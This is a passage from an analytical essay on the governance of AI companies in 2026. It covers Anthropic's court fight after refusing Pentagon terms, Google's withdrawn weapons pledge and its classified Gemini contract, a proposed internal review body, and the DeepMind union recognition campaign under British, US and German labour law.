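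On 26 March Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction, which stopped the government from enforcing the measures while the case went on. She found that Anthropic was likely to win its retaliation claim. On 27 August the court gave summary judgment, a final decision without a trial, and ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists the case as terminated.

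That judgment did not decide Anthropic's other challenge. The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the designation at issue there, so Anthropic won early protection under only one of the two laws.

The ruling in San Francisco protects a company that publicly refuses a government's terms. It does not oblige the Pentagon to buy from that company, and the Pentagon had already turned to OpenAI on the day of the deadline. The ruling also does not oblige Anthropic to keep its red lines. If Amodei had announced in September that he now accepted "all lawful use", no one could have gone to Judge Lin to stop him.

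### Did any rule require the refusal?

The first version of Anthropic's corporate charter, from 2021, defined the company's public benefit as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026). The company later changed this to the long-term benefit of humanity. Neither wording mentions weapons or surveillance. One director could argue that an unreliable autonomous weapon is irresponsible, and another could argue that humanity benefits when democracies have the best military technology. Amodei has made both kinds of argument.

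The directors' duty to balance interests, which comes with being a public benefit corporation, also allowed them to accept or refuse the Pentagon's terms. An informed board could have accepted after recording that it had balanced those interests, or refused, as management did, even though the designation threatened much more revenue than the contract was worth. OpenAI's business arm is also a public benefit corporation and reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that week, so the legal form cannot have determined the decision.

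The trust could not have ordered a refusal, because it only elects and removes directors. The trustees' duty is to see that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission, which leaves room for disagreement about a particular customer. At the time, they had also not yet used their full power over the board. Zinner dates the trust's right to elect four directors to February 2026. But Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that its appointees became a majority only on 14 April, seven weeks after the refusal, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined.

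No shareholder or employee vote required it either, since Founder LLC's majority and the employees' special shares came only with the new charter. Staff could have protested or resigned if management had given in, and Amodei must have known that many of them had joined because of the company's stance on safety. OpenAI's board faced that kind of pressure in 2023, and no rule would have required Anthropic's management to yield to it.

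Management therefore refused by choice. Amodei's statement supports this, since he defended the red lines on their merits and did not claim that the charter or the trustees forced him to refuse. His argument about weapons also depended on how reliable the models were in February 2026. As they improve, the same argument could lead him to accept a use he had rejected.

The structure may still have made the refusal easier. Directors who can cite a public benefit can better answer investors who complain about lost sales, and trustees without shares have no financial reason to press for a deal. These effects are hard to separate from the founders' own convictions, and directors of an ordinary company could also have defended the decision as a business judgment.

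*The Filing*, an essay on thesythesis.ai, argues that Anthropic built its defences against the wrong threat, because the Pentagon captured its mission before Wall Street could. The point about defences is persuasive, since special shares can stop an investor from replacing the board but not a government from cancelling contracts or scaring away customers. The claim that the Pentagon captured Anthropic's mission does not fit the events, since Anthropic kept both red lines and won in court.

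The new charter would do little more to hold Anthropic to those red lines. Suppose the Pentagon repeats its demand in 2027 and management accepts. The trustees could object and replace three directors, but they would need the seventh director's vote to reverse the decision. The founders' three directors would probably support a deal the founders wanted, and the nominating committee could refuse to let the trustees remove the seventh. Employees could vote against overruling the trust, but that would not cancel the contract.

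If Anthropic's founders wanted to refuse again, however, investors angry about the lost revenue could not outvote them or buy enough shares to replace the board. The charter makes it easier for the founders to keep a promise they believe in, but does not stop them from breaking it.

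## Google's weapons pledge and the 2026 Pentagon contract

Anthropic's managers kept their red lines in 2026 because they chose to. Google's published principles had once ruled out AI for weapons in general, which was broader than Anthropic's rule against fully autonomous weapons. Google's managers dropped that rule in February 2025, and in April 2026 the company signed a Pentagon contract on the "all lawful use" terms that Anthropic had refused. Google's promise had taken several forms by then, and only the earliest may have given anyone outside its management a right to enforce it.

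### The conditions of the DeepMind purchase

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. Drawing on a book by the journalist Cade Metz, Lovely writes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that DeepMind's founders had turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much. Mark Zuckerberg would not accept a clause placing DeepMind's technology under an independent ethics board. Google agreed that such a board would govern any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built, and that armed forces would never use DeepMind's technology.

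The ethics board met once, in 2015. It was supposed to be independent of Google, but its members included Google's co-founder Larry Page. In 2017 DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google. Google responded by raising their pay and their staff's pay, and they stayed. Alex Turner, the former DeepMind researcher who lobbied for the cancelled poll of IASEAI's members, writes that the founders wanted a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board, and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused.

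All of this rests on journalists' and insiders' accounts. Neither company appears to have published the 2014 clause, so outsiders cannot tell how it defined military use, whether it expired or who could sue over it. When a journalist said to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, that he had signed a contract ruling out military use, he did not dispute it, which is some indirect evidence that the clause existed.

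Even a well-drafted clause would have been hard to enforce after the sale, because DeepMind was unlikely to sue Google, its new owner. The founders might have sued if they had been parties to the agreement themselves, but they had become Google executives, and they could also have agreed to drop the clause.

### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Google made its next promise in response to a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. Under the contract, Google used machine learning to identify and classify objects in images (Business Law Today, *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, 2026). The images came from drones, and the Pentagon used the analysis for targeting. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking Pichai to cancel the contract, and dozens resigned the next month (Kelleher, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018).

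Google's leaders resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work, which has since become a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The staff had ended Google's part in Maven, but the project continued, much as the psychiatrists' vote in 2006 had shifted the work at Guantánamo to psychologists.

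Days after confirming that it would not renew, Google published its AI Principles. It called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". The text, which Google has left on its blog, lists four kinds of AI that the company would not design or deploy:

- Technologies likely to cause overall harm.
- Weapons, and anything else meant or used mainly to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injury.
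- Surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".
- Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

The ban on harmful technologies had an exception for cases where Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, while the bans on weapons and surveillance had none. But Google also said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue.

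These principles might not have ruled out Maven. Software that labels objects in drone footage does not injure anyone by itself, but it could be said to "directly facilitate" injury when officers use the labels to choose targets. Google's managers would have settled any dispute over this. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai did not specify how the company would be accountable for following its principles. In the principles, Google also announced "a willingness to adapt our approach".

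The principles still had some effect while they lasted. Turner credits them with Google's decision later in 2018 to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract. That year DeepMind, its three founders and Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, also signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, promising to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The letter had no means of enforcement, but some of Google's most senior researchers had personally made a specific promise.

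### The removal of the list

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced new principles in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*. The post does not mention the removal of the bans on weapons and surveillance, or any vote, board resolution or committee that approved the change.

Google's principles were a published policy, so management could withdraw them without consulting Alphabet's shareholders or the employees whose revolt had produced them. Staff learned of the new principles at the same time as the public. By contrast, the University of Kassel's senate needed two readings and a vote to weaken its civil clause, and students had time to organise a ballot in between.

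Hassabis and Manyika gave several reasons. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, that governments and standards bodies had published frameworks companies could follow, and that there was a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies that shared democratic values should work with governments on AI that "supports national security".

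These are reasons to do more military work, but the old list already allowed much of it. They do not explain why Google also dropped its limit on surveillance, which had ruled out only surveillance that violated accepted norms. Google could have kept that limit and narrowed its weapons ban to autonomous weapons.

The new text replaces the list with a judgment about each project. Google promises "appropriate human oversight" (SiliconANGLE, 2025) and says its work will stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It will consider whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks, and whether the customer needs custom research or only widely available general-purpose technology.

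Hassabis denied that this was a retreat. Asked whether he had compromised, he pointed to "much bigger geopolitical uncertainties" and said that Google needed to work with governments. He added, "Nothing's changed about our principles." In his view, the fundamental principle had always been to weigh benefits against harm.

He is right that the 2018 text used the weighing test, which appears there twice. But that text also listed things Google would not do whatever the benefits, and the new one does not. Turner argues that a principle has to commit people in advance, so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. By that standard, Google had given up two principles, and the weighing test it kept was a procedure rather than a principle.

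### The April 2026 contract

Google was already a Pentagon supplier when Anthropic's dispute began. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) announced a deal with the Pentagon's AI office, which signed similar ones with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Intercept sued to obtain more than 400 pages of contract papers and reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". Google was also to brief officials on adversaries' AI tactics and lead seminars on "responsible AI".

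In late April 2026 Google amended its contract so that the Pentagon could use its Gemini models on classified networks, which handle work such as mission planning and weapons targeting. Google itself confirmed that it had signed, according to GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes*. The terms come from people with knowledge of the deal. Business Standard's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works* carries the fullest account, which traces back to a single person who spoke to The Information:

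- The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose".
- The parties agree that the system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons, including the choice of targets, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control".
- Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions by the government.
- Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

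Experts told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the sentence on weapons and surveillance puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The sentence uses "should not", which expresses what the parties consider proper, while contracts normally create duties with words such as "shall" or "must".

Stronger verbs would not have been enough, because the contract, as reported, does not define how much human oversight is "appropriate". The phrase also seems to apply to both surveillance and weapons, in which case the sentence does not cover mass surveillance that officials properly supervise. Much surveillance is also lawful. Legal experts told Nolan that the government can buy data about Americans from commercial brokers and have AI analyse it, which amounts in practice to mass surveillance.

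The clause on filters removes another possible safeguard. A model can be trained to refuse certain requests, whatever the contract says. But Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, reads the contract as requiring Google to remove a safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful.

Bullock thought that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called Google's "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. That evidence is thin, because unpublished terms could undermine OpenAI's assurances. The Intercept found an entirely blacked-out section headed "System Oversight" in OpenAI's amended contract, and no such section in the Google papers it received. But in September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for Google's agreement on classified networks, which may contain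 a similar section.

### Google's defence

Google says it supports the government in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation and the defence of critical infrastructure. *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that the company told the Washington Examiner that access to its commercial models on "industry-standard practices and terms" was a responsible approach to national security. Google also said it still held to the widely shared view that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The Pentagon says it has no interest in either use.

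Part of this defence is reasonable. A company that sells a general tool to an elected government does not usually get to approve each use, and a veto over military operations would give a few executives a lot of power. Other companies had accepted the same terms, so the Pentagon would have had AI on its classified networks without Google. But a supplier can exclude particular uses in its contract, as Anthropic tried to do, without claiming a veto over operations.

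Turner calls the talk of commercial access misleading. Ordinary customers send their requests to Google's servers, where Google can check them for misuse. He assumes that the military instead runs Gemini on its own isolated servers, which send nothing back to Google. This is a guess, but plausible for secret work. He also points out that Google helped make these terms the industry standard by signing them.

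Google may have feared the treatment Anthropic received, which the courts had only partly blocked by late April.

### Petitions and their results

Google's employees petitioned against military work repeatedly.

| Date | Signatures from Google | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | About 4,000 | Cancel Project Maven | Google let the contract lapse |
| May 2024 | Nearly 200, all at DeepMind | End contracts with armed forces and set up a new governance body | No decisive action |
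| Early 2026 | Nearly 1,000, with over 100 from OpenAI | Refuse uses for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Google signed in April |
| Late February 2026 | About 250 | Ask Jeff Dean to stop any deal that crossed these red lines | Google signed in April |
| April 2026 | Over 600, later about 1,000 | Refuse all classified military work | Google signed and kept the contract |

About 5% of DeepMind's staff signed the 2024 letter, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. They argued that cloud and AI contracts with armed forces, including Israel's, broke the AI Principles. Staff could still cite the list against their managers then.

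Turner organised the petition to Dean because he thought Google could replace 100 ordinary engineers but not its chief scientist. He hoped Dean would threaten to leave. Dean and other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. According to the *New York Times*, their signatures added to the worries of some Pentagon officials, who remembered Maven and thought Google might back out again. The signatures may therefore have delayed the contract, but Google still signed it and Dean stayed at the company.

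In the April letter, staff told Pichai that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes" (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). They argued that refusing classified work was the only way to prevent misuse. Turner would have chosen a different limit but signed anyway. According to Tom's Hardware, the letter was delivered on 27 April, the same day as the amendment, so it probably came too late to affect the terms.

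Numbers explain part of the difference from 2018, but the staff's position had also weakened. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had made workers less secure. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the contract because Google had never told them it was negotiating one. Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" worked with the military, but did not explicitly acknowledge the deal.

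Some employees left. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, said that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins (2026), *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Turner resigned from DeepMind in June, and Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori did so in October, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Google replied that it follows "a consistent process" for reviewing government contracts, which includes compliance with its AI principles. Since 2025, those principles have not included a ban on weapons. DeepMind's staff in Britain, meanwhile, had turned to a union.

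### A review body that managers could overrule

Turner had also offered Google's leaders an alternative to signing or refusing. In March 2026 he took days off to write a 25-page framework for military AI, and he later published a version that any AI company could use. It sets two standards. The company's AI may not select and attack targets unless an identifiable person exercises judgment over each attack. It also may not turn bulk data into profiles of people whom investigators have no specific reason to suspect. Missile defence, logistics and research are exempt.

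The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member review body to apply these standards. At least four members would come from AI research and two from teams that work with government customers. The seventh would be someone from outside AI research and engineering, such as an expert in the law of armed conflict.

The body would have ten business days, extendable by ten more, to examine any contract that might involve targeting or profiling before the company signed it. If it found that the contract broke a standard, the company could not sign until the chief scientist or chief executive either began to correct the problem or explained in writing why the company was going ahead. The body could not block the contract. But if most members still disagreed after reading the explanation, an annual report to all the company's AI staff would record that leaders had overruled them and at what level.

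The body could also send its objection to a committee of the company's board, which would not have to act. Sending it would take five votes on targeting and six on profiling, so the two members from government teams could together stop an objection to a surveillance contract from reaching the board, but not one to a weapons contract. Turner treated this route to the board as something he could give up in negotiations.

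He put more effort into making the body hard to remove quietly. Leaders who wanted to dissolve it or change its powers would have to give AI staff 30 days' written notice, with their reasons, and disclose any contracts the body still considered in breach. Cutting its budget or leaving seats empty for a month would count as a change. Under this procedure, Google's employees would have had a month to object in 2025 before the company removed the list.

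The framework has stricter rules for isolated networks, where a company cannot monitor its models. The company could supply only models built for narrow tasks, such as translation, on licences that expire after a year. Putting a general-purpose Gemini model on an isolated network would probably have broken these rules. Pichai could still have signed the April contract, but he would have had to give a written reason, and the staff would have learned that he had overruled his reviewers.

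At the Technical University of Dresden, the executive overruled an advisory commission on a drone engine, and students found out only from leaked documents. Turner's design would prevent that secrecy without giving the reviewers a veto. But management would adopt the framework and could repeal it after the notice period, and employees could not sue if management skipped the notice. The design also depends heavily on the chief scientist, who could appoint sympathetic members and remove troublesome ones as long as he explained each removal to the rest of the body.

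Disclosure works only if leaders care what their staff think. The petitions of 2026 suggest that Google's leaders cared less than they had in 2018. But the employees protesting in 2026 knew the contract mostly from press reports. A finding by senior colleagues who had seen the terms would have been harder for management to dismiss.

Hassabis has a more basic objection to such bodies. He told the writer of a book about DeepMind that a governance board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch". He also thought that people who write firm rules years in advance will probably set the wrong limits. After failing to win independence for DeepMind, he decided he could do more by earning Google's trust and taking part in its decisions.

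DeepMind's own ethics board met once, which supports Hassabis's doubts about boards but gives less support to his alternative, a seat at the table. Turner replies that an executive at the table faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and with shares and friendships at stake. Hassabis had his seat when Google negotiated the April contract, and its limits on weapons and surveillance were still not binding. Outsiders can't tell whether he prevented something worse.

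### How the proposal stalled

Turner first took the framework to Dean. They had lunch on 17 March, and Turner suggested that Dean head the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior members of DeepMind's policy staff evaluate the framework.

According to Turner, the two did not answer until he wrote again several days later. One then sent him to members of their team, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months. Turner returned to the senior staff and warned them that they might not have that long. The Pentagon had given its AI suppliers until 8 July to accept "any lawful use" terms. He asked them to decide whether Hassabis should look at the framework again, and offered to fly to London to answer questions. They did not reply, and Google signed the contract before the end of the month.

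Turner says he still does not know why the evaluation never happened, and that there may have been a legitimate reason. He thinks the proposal's chances fell sharply once Dean declined to champion it. Senior managers had also repeatedly assured him that Google would not sign such a deal, which would have made a framework for it seem less urgent. More generally, he suspects that fear of the Trump administration kept senior people from acting. As with the IASEAI poll, this is one participant's account of private exchanges, and the policy staff have not given theirs.

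Like the advisory group's report at the APA, the proposal was not rejected, but it had no deadline for a decision.

### The drone contest

Google's internal review may have worked in another case, more than two months before the company signed the classified contract. Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest for technology that would let commanders direct swarms of drones by voice, and its proposal was among the successful ones. On 11 February 2026, the company told the government that it was withdrawing. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg (*Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026).

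Google's official reason for withdrawing was a lack of "resourcing". UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest* reports that a spokesperson said Google wanted to focus on work where its models were most effective, and did not answer questions about the review. The records show that the review came before the withdrawal, but not that it caused it. It is also not known who sat on the review, what standard they applied or whether management could have overruled them. Several employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed, so not all the pressure inside Google was against military work.

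Turner, who has good reason to be harsh, accepts the episode as a sign that Google's ethics review sometimes has real force. The episode also fits the distinction in the 2025 principles between custom research and general-purpose technology. The contest's later stages were to cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", which would have required Google to build something for that purpose. In April, Google only gave the Pentagon access to models it already sold, and its spokesperson stressed to Bloomberg that this did not include developing custom ones.

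Anthropic made the opposite choice in both cases. It refused the Pentagon's contract terms. It applied for the drone contest, judging that its entry did not cross its red lines, but the Pentagon did not select it.

Reviewers can apply Google's distinction when a project has a stated purpose. They could read the contest's rules and see that the drones would attack targets. They can learn almost nothing about what the customer will do from a contract for "any lawful government purpose," and on a classified network Google may never find out.

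## The union ballot at Google DeepMind

Google's employees could sign petitions, and Turner could propose a review body, but management was free to ignore both. DeepMind's London staff now want a ballot on whether Google must bargain with two trade unions, and British law would oblige Google to respect the result.

Collective bargaining is negotiation between an employer and a union over the terms on which a group of people work. An employer recognises a union by agreeing to bargain with it, and the law can impose recognition on an employer that refuses. The right to bargain collectively comes from statute, so it does not depend on the consent of Alphabet's directors or shareholders, whereas Anthropic's staff have special votes only because the company put them in its charter. At most AI companies, a union ballot is the only employee vote that can create legal duties for management. Those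 duties are narrow and do not cover the choice of customers.

### From a members' vote to an application

The Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite had already been organising at Google UK over ordinary workplace grievances. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* lists the 2023 layoffs, repeated reorganisations and worries about pay. By November 2025 the two unions had applied for recognition, according to *CAC Outcome* (2025) from the Central Arbitration Committee, the tribunal that decides disputes over union recognition.

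The DeepMind campaign began in February 2025, when Google removed its weapons pledge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED.

In spring 2026, CWU members at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. DeepMind's staff in general did not vote, as Nolan (2026) notes in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. The union's public statements give the percentage but not the number of voters, so the result shows little about opinion in the office. Sources also disagree on the date. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, which relies on The Guardian, puts the vote in April, when staff had heard that a Pentagon deal was close. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) puts it in May.

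The unions then wrote to Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google UK, and gave her ten working days to recognise them. Google refused in a letter of 19 May. A spokesperson said it had declined "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", but offered to meet through Acas, the public conciliation service (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)). That gave the two sides 20 working days for talks, which they could extend, according to Reuters.

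The talks did not produce an agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had left the talks to human resources and labour relations staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google says it has acted in good faith from the start.

On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee. No ballot had taken place by 1 December, when Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, described it as coming soon. She says the unions would represent 1,200 staff, while WIRED reported roughly 1,000, in product-focused roles. The committee must accept the application and settle which jobs it covers before anyone votes, and this can take a long time. In May 2025 the CWU applied to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge. More than a year later, the committee declared that the union was not entitled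 to recognition (Central Arbitration Committee, *Recognition Decision*, 2026).

The DeepMind application came two weeks after a rule change that helps unions. Previously, a union needed a majority of those voting and yes votes from at least 40% of the whole group. According to *Statutory Recognition*, the committee's guide to applications made from 30 October 2026, a union now needs only a majority of those voting. If 600 of 1,200 staff voted, the union would now need 301 yes votes instead of 480. The committee can also skip the ballot if more than half of the group already belong to the union.

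A weak application is risky because once the committee accepts an application, it cannot accept another from the same union for substantially the same group for three years.

Unions also gained a legal right of access to workplaces on 30 October, and employers that keep refusing access can be fined up to £500,000, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026). Google promptly agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices. That agreement does not cover DeepMind, but UA.News expects a separate arrangement there (*Google grants Prospect access to 7,000 UK employees*).

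### What recognition would compel

The staff behind the campaign want Google to restore its pledge against AI for weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. They also want it to stop supplying the Israeli and American militaries altogether. A ban on weapons alone would not satisfy the employee who told Computer Weekly, in *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, that even administrative uses of Google's models made what they called Israel's genocide of Palestinians "cheaper, faster and more efficient".

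Google would not have to negotiate any of these demands. Schedule A1 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* defines collective bargaining, for the purposes of compulsory recognition, as negotiation over pay, hours and holidays. The unions' petition to Google's British staff, Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, asks for bargaining only on those subjects. Two DeepMind employees who support the union told Steinhorn that management now argues that bargaining is limited to these subjects, which is correct under the statute.

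Even on pay, Google would only have to negotiate. If the two sides cannot agree on a procedure for negotiating, the Central Arbitration Committee sets one, which is legally enforceable unless they agree otherwise. A judge could therefore order Google to hold the meetings that procedure requires, but not to grant a pay rise.

The employer and the unions can agree to add subjects to their negotiations. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that collective agreements can also cover discipline and the "allocation of work or duties", and a right to refuse a project fits easily under either. Google would have no duty to discuss such a right, but a union with a guaranteed place in pay negotiations could accept a smaller rise in exchange for it. The union could also ask that people who turn down military projects keep their full bonus, which is arguably a question of pay.

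Even if Google agreed to restore the weapons pledge, the unions might not be able to enforce it in court. Under section 179 of the same Act, courts must conclusively presume that the parties did not intend a collective agreement to be legally enforceable, unless it is in writing and includes a statement that they did. British employers and unions usually leave that statement out. Without it, the pledge would be no more enforceable in court than Google's old AI Principles, although breaking it would provoke an organised workforce.

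The unions could ask for the missing sentence, but they would also have to check which company was signing. The employer in this dispute is a British subsidiary of Alphabet, while Google's American business deals with the Pentagon. A subsidiary's promise would not ordinarily bind its parent, so an enforceable pledge would need the signature of the company that sells to the military.

### A right to refuse in each contract

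A right to refuse work could bind Google even if the collective agreement could not. Many British employment contracts contain a clause that incorporates terms agreed with a union. Google could also put the right directly into each contract. Either way, the employee could enforce it without the union's help.

Courts will enforce only the parts of a collective agreement that suit an individual contract. In *Malone v British Airways* (2010), cabin crew tried to enforce an agreement on the minimum number of crew on each flight. The Court of Appeal held that individuals could not do so, partly because a few employees could then have disrupted the airline's flights. A term reading "the company shall not develop weapons" would probably fail for the same reason. A term that lets an individual employee decline certain work without losing pay or grade would have a much better chance of being enforced.

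Without such a term, an employee must follow lawful and reasonable instructions, and Google could treat a refusal as misconduct. If the contract included the term, an engineer dismissed for declining to train a targeting model could sue for breach of contract and would have a stronger claim for unfair dismissal. If she won, she would probably receive money, because British courts and tribunals seldom make an employer take someone back. Google could not normally remove the term from an existing contract without the employee's consent, but it could leave the term out of new contracts, and the protection would then cover fewer people as existing staff left.

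British law already contains a conscience clause of this kind for abortion. Section 4 of the Abortion Act 1967 allows people with a conscientious objection to refuse "to participate in any treatment" authorised by the Act, except in certain emergencies. Two Glasgow midwives who supervised a labour ward argued that this excused them from delegating or supporting work on abortions. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that participating meant taking part "in a hands-on capacity".

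The same dispute could arise at DeepMind over what counts as working on a military project. Because the Pentagon gets Google's ordinary models, a researcher who improves Gemini's reasoning may also improve the version on a classified network. On a narrow reading like the Supreme Court's, she could refuse to adapt Gemini for a military customer but could not refuse to improve Gemini itself. A broad reading would let everyone who works on Gemini decline the main part of their job, which Google is unlikely to accept.

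Staff also need to know what they are working on, so a useful clause would have to require managers to disclose a project's customer and purpose. Secrecy rules might prevent this for classified work, in which case the clause could let employees decline any project whose purpose they are not allowed to know.

DeepMind's contracts currently restrain its employees more than its leaders. Sofia Liguori, who had helped organise the union campaign, made her employment agreement public when she resigned in October. Steinhorn reports that it barred staff from expressing negative opinions about DeepMind for the rest of their lives, and that the company is now looking to amend existing contracts. Publicity prompted this effort before any ballot, and the effort shows that Google can revise its employees' contracts together when it wants to.

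### Refusing the work and stopping it

A right to refuse protects the person who objects, but it does not let that person or the union stop Google from doing the work with other staff.

Suppose a targeting project needs 20 engineers and 50 people in London have the right skills. If 40 of them refuse, Google can assign the remaining 10 and find another 10 in its American offices, where a British contract clause does not apply. The project goes ahead, perhaps a few weeks late. The refusals would stop it only if Google could neither find replacements nor buy the work from a supplier.

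The DeepMind staff have more leverage than this example suggests. Liguori told Steinhorn that systems such as Gemini need continuous maintenance and that the companies "cannot afford strikes". DeepMind's researchers are also hard to replace. In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), a software developer at DeepMind says that staff might discuss a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini. Liguori says in HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* that petitions were not enough and that staff should have gone on strike this year.

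A strike over military contracts could be unlawful. British law protects strike calls by unions only in a trade dispute, which must relate wholly or mainly to matters such as working conditions, duties or dismissals. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a broadcasting union threatened to stop the transmission of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute and granted an injunction. But one of the judges, Lord Denning, suggested that the result might have been different if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

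His remark means that the union could benefit from demanding a right to refuse even if Google never grants it, because the demand could turn a protest about foreign policy into a dispute about employees' duties. But Lord Cross later said, in a 1982 shipping case, that a union could not turn a dispute unrelated to employment terms into one about them merely by demanding that the employer put suitable terms into employees' contracts. A court would therefore look at what a strike at DeepMind was mainly about, and Google could quote the campaign's public demand that it leave its contracts with the Pentagon and Israel.

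Staff who act without a union take a larger risk. Google fired 28 employees in 2024 after protests against Project Nimbus.

### Google's position and the staff who object

Google says it respects employees' right to make an informed decision about joining a union. It told WIRED that it had listened to "both those seeking to unionize and those opposed". When it signed the agreement with Prospect, it said it wanted to preserve the "respectful, direct dialogue our culture is built on" (ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). It also rightly denies that its staff have already voted to unionise.

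According to Steinhorn's sources, management at first told staff that unions were undemocratic. That objection had some force against a vote of CWU members alone, but it is weaker against a secret ballot of everyone the unions would represent.

The main press reports do not include the opposed employees' case, so their reasons are partly guesswork. Some may want to do defence work, like the Google employees who were disappointed when the company left the drone contest. Others may prefer to negotiate their own pay, but a recognised union bargains for everyone in the group, including people who voted no. Some may want a union's help with pay but not want it to campaign over Gaza. Objections to being represented by the union will be harder to answer if the ballot passes on a low turnout.

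### Bargaining in America, co-determination in Germany

DeepMind's organisers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will copy their campaign in Britain. American and German law would give them different powers.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Power over a military contract |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory recognition in Britain | Pay, hours and holidays | None |
| Certified union in the United States | Wages, hours and other conditions of employment | A right to bargain over the effects on staff |
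| German works council | Workplace rules, working time and monitoring technology, among others | None over the decision to sign |
| Employee seats on a German supervisory board | Oversight of executives, and approval of transactions the board has reserved | Up to half the votes, but the chair can break a tie |

American law requires employers to bargain over more subjects than British law does. A union that wins an election could probably make an employer negotiate over a rule against disciplining people who refuse weapons work, because discipline is a condition of employment. If the employer agreed to the rule, the union could enforce the contract in federal court under a 1947 statute, whereas British law presumes that such contracts are not legally enforceable.

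US employers generally have no duty to bargain with a union over their choice of customers. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), a company that cleaned nursing homes had ended its contract with one of them in a dispute over its fee and dismissed the cleaners who worked there. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects on its staff, but not over whether to end the contract. In an earlier case, Justice Potter Stewart had described such decisions as lying "at the core of entrepreneurial control", and a decision to sell models to the Pentagon would almost certainly be treated the same way. A union may raise the subject, but the employer can decline to discuss it, and the union may not hold up the rest of a labor agreement by insisting on it.

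German employees have two kinds of representation besides unions. In workplaces with at least five permanent employees, they can elect a works council, which has a right of co-determination over matters such as working time and technology that monitors staff. The employer cannot introduce such measures without the council's agreement or a ruling from a conciliation panel. Written agreements between the council and the employer apply directly to every employee they cover, without the extra step through individual contracts that British law requires. But a council has no veto over what the company makes or sells.

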